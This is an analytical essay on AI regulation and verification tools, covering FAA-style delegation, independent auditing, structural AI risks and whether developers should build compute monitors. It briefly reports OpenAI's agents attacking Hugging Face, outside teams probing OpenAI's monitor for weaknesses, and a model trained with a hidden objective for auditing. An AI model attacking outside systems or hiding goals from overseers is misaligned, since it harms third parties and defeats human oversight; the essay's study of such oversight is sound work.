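In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the agency's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer. Certification went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down.

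In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing had the necessary knowledge, but the employees who held it depended on the company for their careers.

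This comparison supports Amodei's call for third-party testers, since they would not be the developer's own staff. It also shows that an agency's legal power to block a product is not enough if the agency relies on the manufacturer to know when to use that power.

### Why regulators still need the industry

Governments delegate because doing the work themselves is expensive. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. AI regulators start with far fewer specialists, and the companies have most of the practical knowledge of how to train and monitor the largest models. An agency that refused their help might write a test that engineers could easily defeat, or one that measured nothing important.

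Industry engineers also draft many of the technical standards that governments later adopt. Agent protocols and C2PA's provenance records both began this way. Under SB 813, the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. An engineer at one company has a reason to expose a test that favours another, so competitors can check one another, though less effectively when a lenient test would suit them all.

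A government regulator can also serve the wrong interests even when AI companies don't influence it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, healthcare providers, universities and other established groups, which could press a central regulator to protect them. This is a serious objection to putting all authority in one agency, but a weaker argument for private oversight, because a private body funded by developers' fees faces pressure from a smaller and more concentrated group.

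The best reason to let developers help is that rules often fail before anyone can enforce them when the tools they depend on don't exist. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several California bills that lost a requirement for independent audits in the legislature, including SB 53, the state's main law on advanced AI. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, trade associations had called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how.

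This is partly true, but TechNet then opposed the bill that would have begun to build such a framework. It also objected to mandatory audits in Illinois because no national standards existed. The lack of a tool can therefore be a real difficulty as well as a convenient argument for delay, and building the tool at least removes that argument.

### Safeguards and where governments have tried them

One safeguard is to publish the specification of every instrument. The IETF does this with its drafts for agent signatures, so outsiders can find the flaws, and California's agency must publish its criteria for verifiers. In August 2026, by contrast, the White House did not release its framework for evaluating AI models, though it reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports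 critics' concern that this could give some companies a head start. Evaluators have good reason to keep individual questions about weapons secret, but much less reason to hide the number of attempts or the pass mark, which in the earlier example determined whether the company could release its model.

Public money can reduce dependence on the companies. Britain pays for its AI Security Institute, which develops the testing framework Inspect, and the American government paid for the nuclear laboratories' work on verification. Anthropic itself has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators. California's plans are more modest. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run, without paying for any audits. A state could charge developers a levy and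 pay the auditors itself. Illinois already requires large developers to pay fees that help fund the administration of its act.

Having someone other than the audited company choose the auditor has the best experimental support. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

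The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. Even so, the result is strong enough that a state designing AI audits should have to justify letting companies choose their auditors.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and then create an assignment system by rule, using the Senate's version unless an alternative would work better. But the law also let the commission judge what was necessary or appropriate, and the commission never created a system. Congress gave the regulator less discretion after the Boeing crashes. It required the Federal Aviation Administration to approve each person an aircraft manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf,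 although the manufacturer still employs them.

Governments can also keep control of the thresholds. The EU and Illinois already set the amount of training compute that brings a developer or model under their rules, but Illinois leaves the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the developers. The Federal Reserve takes a stricter approach in its stress tests for large banks. The banks supply data, but the Federal Reserve chooses the hypothetical recession and estimates each bank's losses with its own models. An AI regulator could similarly choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and let developers run the test. It would need enough specialists of its own to recognise a bad test.

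Finally, outsiders can try to fool the instrument before anyone relies on it. FT-34 did this for warhead inspection, and METR and Redwood did so inside an AI company when they searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitor. Auditors need such tests too. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. California could test applicants on similar models with known faults, prepared by people who work for neither the developers nor the auditors, and designate only the applicants who find enough of the faults.

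## Which causes of structural risk the tools can reach

Some structural risks arise because people can't see what others are doing, but some persist even when everyone can see the harm. A tool that only provides information will do little about the second kind. For example, an auditor who finds every fault in a model can't stop companies from using it to replace their staff.

### Six structural causes

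Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, traces structural risk to the forces of trust, power and incentives, which can reinforce one another. For example, a government that distrusts a rival might put untested AI into its defence systems, which would give the rival a reason to do the same. Each of the main causes involves at least one of these forces.

- Racing under mutual suspicion. Commercial and national races feed each other, because governments that fear falling behind invest more in AI and so intensify the competition between companies. Kilian adds that American limits on chip exports, partly a product of distrust, created a black market and sped up China's own chip industry.
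- An unstable military balance. AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by threatening each side's ability to strike back, and Kilian notes that suspicion alone might be enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in cyber conflict, where states already feel pressure to break into each other's networks pre-emptively.
- Diffuse responsibility among many agents. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, includes harm from AI that many people built and for which nobody is uniquely accountable. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, the New York stock market fell more than a thousand points in minutes, partly because trading programs misread signals.
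- Regulators' lack of information. According to Reuel and colleagues, officials often know too little to tell when they should intervene or which policy would work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators' lack of resources and competence is usually the biggest obstacle to changing incentives within a country.
- Concentration of power. The owners of powerful AI may take most of its benefits and use them to strengthen their position. An AI race also pushes governments towards the products of a few leading companies, on which they then depend.
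- Gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces these, people's votes and purchases will carry less weight, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

### What 272 experts expect

Nobody has measured how dangerous these causes are, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the danger of 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used the Delphi method over three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe,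 included harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe from "competitive dynamics", the study's term for racing between developers or states, at 16.6 per cent if nobody took further measures and about 7 per cent with "pragmatic mitigations". Their estimate for the centralization of power fell from 18 per cent to 11. They expected mitigations to remove almost three-fifths of the risk from racing but only about two-fifths of the risk from centralized power. Saeri and colleagues' caveat that higher estimates have more room to fall can't explain this difference, because the estimate for centralized power started higher and fell less.

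The study doesn't show that verification tools would cause either reduction. It defined pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The percentages may also be too high, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### When a tool can act on a cause

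By one simple criterion, a tool can act on a cause when the harm depends on someone being unable to observe a fact they would act on. The pollution audits in Gujarat met this criterion, because factories cut their emissions once auditors reported those emissions more honestly. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit probably didn't, because better measurements would have done little to change the minds of people who wanted a delay.

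Military rivalry shows that the kind of action matters too. If inspectors confirmed that a rival could locate all of a country's missile submarines, that country's government would certainly act, but it might do so by preparing to launch its missiles earlier in a crisis. The criterion should therefore also require that the likely response would reduce the harm.

People can also get used to warnings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) examines three technological disasters and argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. Managers may ignore an evaluator's report of a weakness if they have seen the same report many times and nothing has gone wrong.

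The criterion works less well for tools that restrict people. A chip that shuts down when its licence expires is effective without anyone learning anything new, but a government must first decide how much computing to allow.

The tables apply the criterion to each tool, assuming it works as designed. "Direct" means someone already has the power and a reason to respond well, and lacks only the fact the tool would provide. "If used" means an institution must first make a rule or decision. "No" means the tool does not act on the cause.

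| Tool | Racing under suspicion | Unstable military balance | Diffuse responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute accounts | Direct: companies willing to slow down can check that rivals have done so | No: company accounts don't reveal what weapons can do | If used: job logs can help trace an internal agent |
| Data-centre monitors | Direct: states willing to pause can check for secret training | If used: a treaty could limit large military training runs | No: the verifier gets a verdict and doesn't learn which agent acted |
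| Chip location and licences | If used: governments must agree on limits | If used: export controls may slow a rival's military, or provoke it | No: a chip's location doesn't identify the agents it runs |
| Agent credentials | No: they don't reveal what developers are training | If used: they could help a state explain an accidental intrusion | Direct: a bank can refuse an agent with no known owner |
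| Content marks | No: a file's origin doesn't reveal the pace of research | No: they can't show whether missiles would survive an attack | If used: platforms must keep the marks and show them |
| Audit tools | If used: evaluators need permission to check and publish whether a company kept its promises | If used: a state must decide to restrain the abilities that tests find | If used: companies must open their logs to investigators |

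| Tool | Regulators' lack of information | Concentration of power | Gradual loss of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute accounts | Direct: regulators get figures they could otherwise only estimate | If used: a competition authority could cite them as evidence | If used: they can support a slowdown that delays displacement |
| Data-centre monitors | If used: a law or treaty must let officials install them | No: they check what data centres do and leave ownership unchanged | If used: they can verify a slowdown between states |
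| Chip location and licences | Direct: export officials learn where to send inspectors | If used: licences could cap one owner's computing | If used: governments must accept the lost output |
| Agent credentials | If used: someone must collect incidents and sort them by developer | No: they may increase dependence on large platforms | If used: they could help measure how much AI agents spend |
| Content marks | If used: regulators need access to the detectors | No: they don't change who profits from AI content | If used: they could help measure AI's share of popular culture |
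| Audit tools | Direct: tests reveal abilities and faults that companies haven't disclosed | If used: courts or regulators must respond to abuses | No: a model can pass every test and still replace workers |

Only six of the 36 pairs get the highest grade, and none of those concerns the military balance, concentrated power or the gradual loss of influence. The two that concern racing assume that each rival would prefer to stop if the other did. In 20 of the 36 pairs, the tool depends on an institution that may not exist yet.

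### Labour displacement and concentrated power

When a company replaces its staff with AI, the company, the staff and the tax office usually know. Publicity might even speed the process up. For example, if three insurers each spend $100 to handle a claim and one cuts this to $60 by using AI, the other two will probably do the same if they learn how. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to become less competitive, and workers and employers to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace.

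Governments could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of GDP in the United States has gone to paying for labour, so governments have needed a working population. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, who would depend on it for their income.

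Some of the relevant facts are hidden. For example, people could lose control over the economy while it grew quickly, and the usual statistics might not show this. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI mainly makes. Kilian proposes an index of how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces integrate it, how well policy responds, and how much people depend on it.

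A single index could hide large changes in the areas it combines. Suppose analysts score each of Kilian's four areas from 1 to 10, with 10 the most worrying, and average the results. A country that scores 4 on dependence and 6 on policy and the other two areas gets 5.5. If its dependence score rose to 8 and its policy score improved to 2, it would still get 5.5. Publishing the separate scores would avoid this.

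Such measurements would be most useful early, while voters and workers still have enough influence to act on them. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. The researchers also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

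*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A verified pause would interrupt that progress and give people more time to adapt, but they would still need to work out how. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work will probably take place in society, by managing how people adopt AI and making sure that they can meet their basic needs.

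Concentrated power is also easy to see from public information. One expert in the Delphi study noted that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual models can't solve such problems, which call for competition policy, labour protection and other forms of governance. An account of a company's compute might help a competition authority prove its case, but the authority would still need the legal power and political support to act.

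Some monitoring tools could make the concentration worse, because they give power to whoever licenses chips or approves agents. Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit takes 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as Illinois does.

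The power of whoever controls the monitoring is harder to limit. A government that can inspect every large data centre to protect the public could also use that access to watch or pressure its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture, where a state that protects its citizens from harmful AI content gains power over what they see. Devices that report only whether someone broke a rule reduce this danger, as would shared control of the licensing keys. But people would still have to agree on the rules and on who holds the keys.

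### Techno-solutionism and missing tools

These limits seem to support the critics of techno-solutionism. Ben Green argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) that technical solutions to social problems typically fail and can make the problems worse. His example is algorithmic discrimination. People have often responded to it by defining fairness in narrow mathematical terms, which leaves in place the social conditions behind much of the harm. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) applies the criticisms that Green and the writer Evgeny Morozov make to AI executives, and warns that people rush to adopt a technology before anyone has properly defined the problem.

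Compute accounts could distract regulators and companies from the question of who should decide how fast AI develops, if the two sides spend years arguing over whether capabilities research takes 20 or 26 per cent of a company's compute. Work on CORRTEX seems to have similarly distracted from a complete nuclear test ban.

Reuel and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that many AI governance problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving affected countries a say in international decisions. But they point out that governments often lack the tools to carry out their own proposed policies, and argue that technical progress would make governance more robust overall.

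Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that an institution that can't check claims about what is technically possible may lose influence to someone who can. Stix therefore recommends that governance bodies have some technical capacity of their own. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that statutes, regulations and court decisions alone can hardly establish adequate controls on AI, which is why governments have turned to technical standards bodies. This difficulty is real, although Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

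A missing tool can make an institution unworkable. In the Delphi study, one expert suggested that AI developers form a mutual insurance company, which they would own together and use to police one another. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. Their expected annual losses are $100 million and $500 million. If the insurer has equal numbers of each and can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone about $300 million a year to cover its losses. The careful developers would then overpay by $200 million and might leave. With reliable audits, the insurer could charge each developer its own expected loss, and a careless developer would save $400 million a year in premiums by becoming careful.

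The audits would have no effect without the insurer, which could hardly stay in business without them. The criticism of techno-solutionism therefore applies most strongly to people who build a tool without knowing who would use it. Before paying for a tool, a funder could ask its designers to name the institution that would receive the results and a decision the results could change.

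## Whether AI developers should build these tools

Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its safety plan partly because the remedies often need new norms or institutions. That isn't a reason for developers to leave the tools to society as well, because deciding how AI should be governed is different from making the decision enforceable. A company that makes speed cameras doesn't set the speed limit, but the council needs some way to measure speed in order to enforce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) draws the same distinction for a worldwide halt to AI development. Even people who oppose a halt shouldn't object to being able to carry one out if the world decides to.

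Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, says that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI progress. He also thinks it is urgent to start building the capacity for countries to verify an agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Wolfe's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Building an instrument isn't completely separate from setting policy, because whoever designs it settles some policy questions. If a meter counts only training compute, for example, its designers have in effect exempted inference. A developer could keep the two roles separate by building the instrument and letting a public body choose what to measure and set the limit. This shows only that it is permissible for a developer to build the tools, and whether it should is harder to settle.

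### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control how fast the most advanced AI develops, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

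Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives such as Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz cites an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

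Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within about a day. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither statement offered money, engineers or a data centre for trials. One signatory at OpenAI praised the letter for asking the government to do something the companies could not do alone. Companies do need governments for a treaty or an antitrust exemption, but a single company could install a prototype monitor on one of its own racks without permission.

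### What developers have that others lack

In September 2026, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately rather than wait for the federal government, and to make it verifiable by third parties. They said that developers had "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act, and that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond. They added that the framework would not replace government action.

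*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes the most detailed case that this work needs AI expertise. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. For example, one treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable measurement that shows whether a military AI system will escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control experts can't solve the problem without people who understand the models.

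Fujimoto and Benz's argument covers only military AI, and it supports a role for AI researchers in general. Many of them don't work for developers, including Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Developers' expertise also has limits. The United Nations brief on verification says that even the companies that build frontier models struggle to verify many of the models' properties. Developers know far more about what their chips are doing than about these properties, and most verification proposals concern chips.

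Access may matter more than expertise. Only the companies have the workload records that Dean and Larsen would audit, and outsiders would need real examples of research jobs to train a classifier to recognise hidden research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught what led to the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders can examine that stage only if the developer lets them.

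Developers can also test a tool at full scale, which a university group can't easily do. The gateway described earlier has run only in simulation, far below the speed of a real data-centre cable. A developer has the cables and traffic to test it at full speed, and staff who know how the network fails.

The argument from responsibility is that those who profit from a race should help pay for the means to slow it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The argument applies even if developers act in good faith. Each may sincerely want a slower race and still add to it, a position that the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma.

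A developer that pauses its own work also has a selfish reason to build the tools. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused work on most of its capable models in September 2026 and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI now wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones. If it could prove that it had paused and check whether its rivals had, it would have a better chance of persuading them to pause too. But a developer that expects to beat its rivals has the opposite incentive, so self-interest alone won't lead every developer to build the tools.

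### Would a rival trust the device?

Fujimoto and Benz see trust as a major obstacle because countries would need a computing system that all of them accept for sensitive measurements. They call this an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a monitor that OpenAI designed, and OpenAI would have little reason to install one from a Chinese company.

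American companies have a more encouraging record of using rivals' tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID, which Google DeepMind invented. However, a company that adopts a rival's watermark runs the software itself and loses little if it works badly, whereas a company that slows down because a monitor indicates that its rival has slowed down could lose a great deal if the monitor is wrong.

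The best reply is that a rival needn't trust the maker if it can check the product. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses mutual verification of hardware and code, in which each side examines the equipment. Suppose the maker delivers 100 identical devices and the rival takes apart 20 chosen at random. If the maker had tampered with ten, the rival would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This works only if the inspectors would recognise the tampering, which is why the gateway's designers avoided any processor that both sides would have to trust. Amodo, the firm building a pilot monitor, similarly argues that verification would let the United States and China pace AI without naive trust. So a developer could reasonably design a device for use between rivals if it publishes the design and lets the other side choose which units to inspect.

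### Would it take people away from safety research?

Engineers who build monitors can't spend the same hours making models safe. This would be a serious loss if safety teams are already too small, and Mowshowitz thinks all the leading companies massively underinvest in alignment. Amodei's case for pacing also depends on safety research, since he thinks slowing down makes sense only if companies use the time well.

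The cost can be estimated roughly. Suppose 100 researchers would need 24 months to make a new kind of model safe. If five of them built verification tools instead, the remaining 95 would need

100 × 24 / 95 ≈ 25.3 months,

which is a delay of 1.3 months. If the tools created a one in five chance of a 12-month slowdown, the expected gain would be 2.4 months. On these invented figures the diversion is worthwhile, but it would not be if the chance of a slowdown were one in ten.

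Building a monitor would probably take less from alignment research than the example suggests, because it mostly needs network, hardware and security engineers. The work is also small for companies of this size, since a team of 20 would be less than half a per cent of Anthropic's staff. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. A company that can reassign that many people can spare a few for verification without taking them from alignment research.

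### Would it make racing look responsible?

A company might also use the tools to look responsible while it continues to race. In a criticism reprinted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects to the July letter's use of the terms "security measures" and "oversight". He thinks these terms lead readers to believe that ordinary techniques can handle self-improving superintelligent machines, and he doubts that they can.

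Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, which pushes competitors to copy it. Amodei says this strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that competitors then race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If verification tools became one of those practices, they could provide another justification for staying ahead.

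An announcement in the same essay shows how this might look. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company itself also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The post adds that Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though an index change may explain some of the rise.

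But this example is a better argument for building the tools than against it. The company got its good publicity without any verification, and an audited compute account could have shown whether a large training run began in November or January. It could not have shown whether six weeks was long enough, so the reassurance would still have been partly misplaced. The other reply to Soares is that stronger measures need the same tools. His institute wants an international halt, and its researchers design verification systems because a halt would depend on them.

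### Should the public own the instruments?

OpenAI provides much of the argument for public ownership of these tools. In a policy statement, it says that the leading companies largely set their own rules for severe risks, and that democratically accountable standards and independent verification should replace this private system. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. If the rules should be public, it is odd for the regulated companies to own the tools used to check their compliance.

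However, the companies can build an instrument and then give it to someone else. Google handed its payment protocol to an industry association, and a developer could likewise hand a monitor's code, specification and signing keys to a government agency. The agency would then need engineers who understood the monitor well enough to change it. Otherwise it would call the developer whenever something broke, and the developer would keep much of the influence that the transfer was meant to remove.

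### What developers have contributed so far

The published record for 2025 and 2026 is uneven. The table leaves out gifts of money, which are harder to assign to one purpose.

| Company | Built or opened to outsiders | Withheld or opposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Watermarks that competitors now use; METR's access to Google's internal models for a risk report | Left structural risks out of its safety plan |
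| OpenAI | A text watermark and a public image checker; two evaluators for three weeks to test its agent monitor; agreements for four longer assessments | Doesn't let Transluce publish results about internal models |
| Anthropic | The auditing tool Petri; employee-like access for six METR staff | Doesn't publish how it divides its compute; keeps model architecture from METR |
| Nvidia | Location software that covers more than 100,000 chips | Belonged to an industry group that called mandatory tracking untested |

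Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't share everything relevant to safety with the public, and names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see what the public can't, but CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits even to METR. The first two restrictions are easy to defend. The third could matter for verification, because predicting how much computing a job needs requires knowing roughly how the model works.

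OpenAI has also made voluntary agreements with the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to OpenAI's policy agenda. In August 2026 it announced help for public bodies that oversee the use of AI in national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). This help is meant to give them expertise and tools for checking governments, so it does little to help anyone check OpenAI. Anthropic has supported a legal duty on a supplier, since Amodei backs the Chip Security Act in his November essay.

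The sums that companies have published are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. It pays for safety research in general, including independent evaluations. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $10 million on computing about every five hours. Google DeepMind's joint call for research on interacting agents offers a similar amount to the fund, and the partners have not said how much each contributes. For comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR, 2026).

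Larger gifts have gone to other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion over a year to causes including life sciences, health research and reducing some of AI's harmful effects. OpenAI has also supported outside work on economic policy, such as a Tax Foundation study of how AI could change government revenue. That work is relevant to job losses, which monitoring tools can't prevent, so it is a reasonable use of money. But no developer appears to have published a budget for verifying compute, or to have let an outside group test a monitoring tool on a working data centre.

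### Three ways to divide the work

Developers could build the tools themselves, give access and money to others who build them, or leave governments to commission them.

| Arrangement | Closest example | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers build | SynthID | Engineers can test on real traffic from the first day | The company can withhold the tool, as OpenAI did with its early text watermark |
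| Developers give access and money | METR at Anthropic | The builder has less reason to hide a fault | The company chooses whom to admit and what they see |
| Governments commission | The Vela satellites | The agency that relies on the tool sets its purpose | Governments move slowly and have few specialists |

The second arrangement depends heavily on its terms. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible, but companies can still tighten the terms they negotiate. Pooled funds reduce dependence on any one donor, and a law guaranteeing access would reduce it further.

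For the third, the American think tank IFP has a fairly complete plan. CAISI and industry would jointly lead a consortium that builds prototypes, gives companies, government and non-profits access to test hardware, and oversees construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists would fund prizes, and two federal research agencies would run their own programmes. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. A 0.5% levy on Anthropic's computing costs would by itself raise about that much.

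Joint leadership would bring in engineers the government lacks, but it would also give the companies a say in how good the instruments become. That risk of capture would be smaller if industry supplied staff and equipment while CAISI alone decided what counts as a pass. An American consortium also can't decide what China will accept, so Chinese engineers would have to examine the designs or build half of the system before a treaty could rely on it.

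Who should build a tool seems to depend on who has to believe its results. Developers should write the software that logs their own workloads, because they know their systems and would need most of it anyway. Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays should then try to fool the software. Lifland's compute disclosures divide the work roughly this way. Outside evaluators should write the tests of models, since they need deep access and lose credibility if the company writes the test. Governments should commission any device meant to check another state, because they will have to act on what it shows.

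Even that last kind of device needs somewhere to run. A developer that endorsed the July letter could offer Amodo or a similar group one rack of chips, a few network engineers and permission to publish any failures. This would cost little and require no treaty or antitrust exemption.
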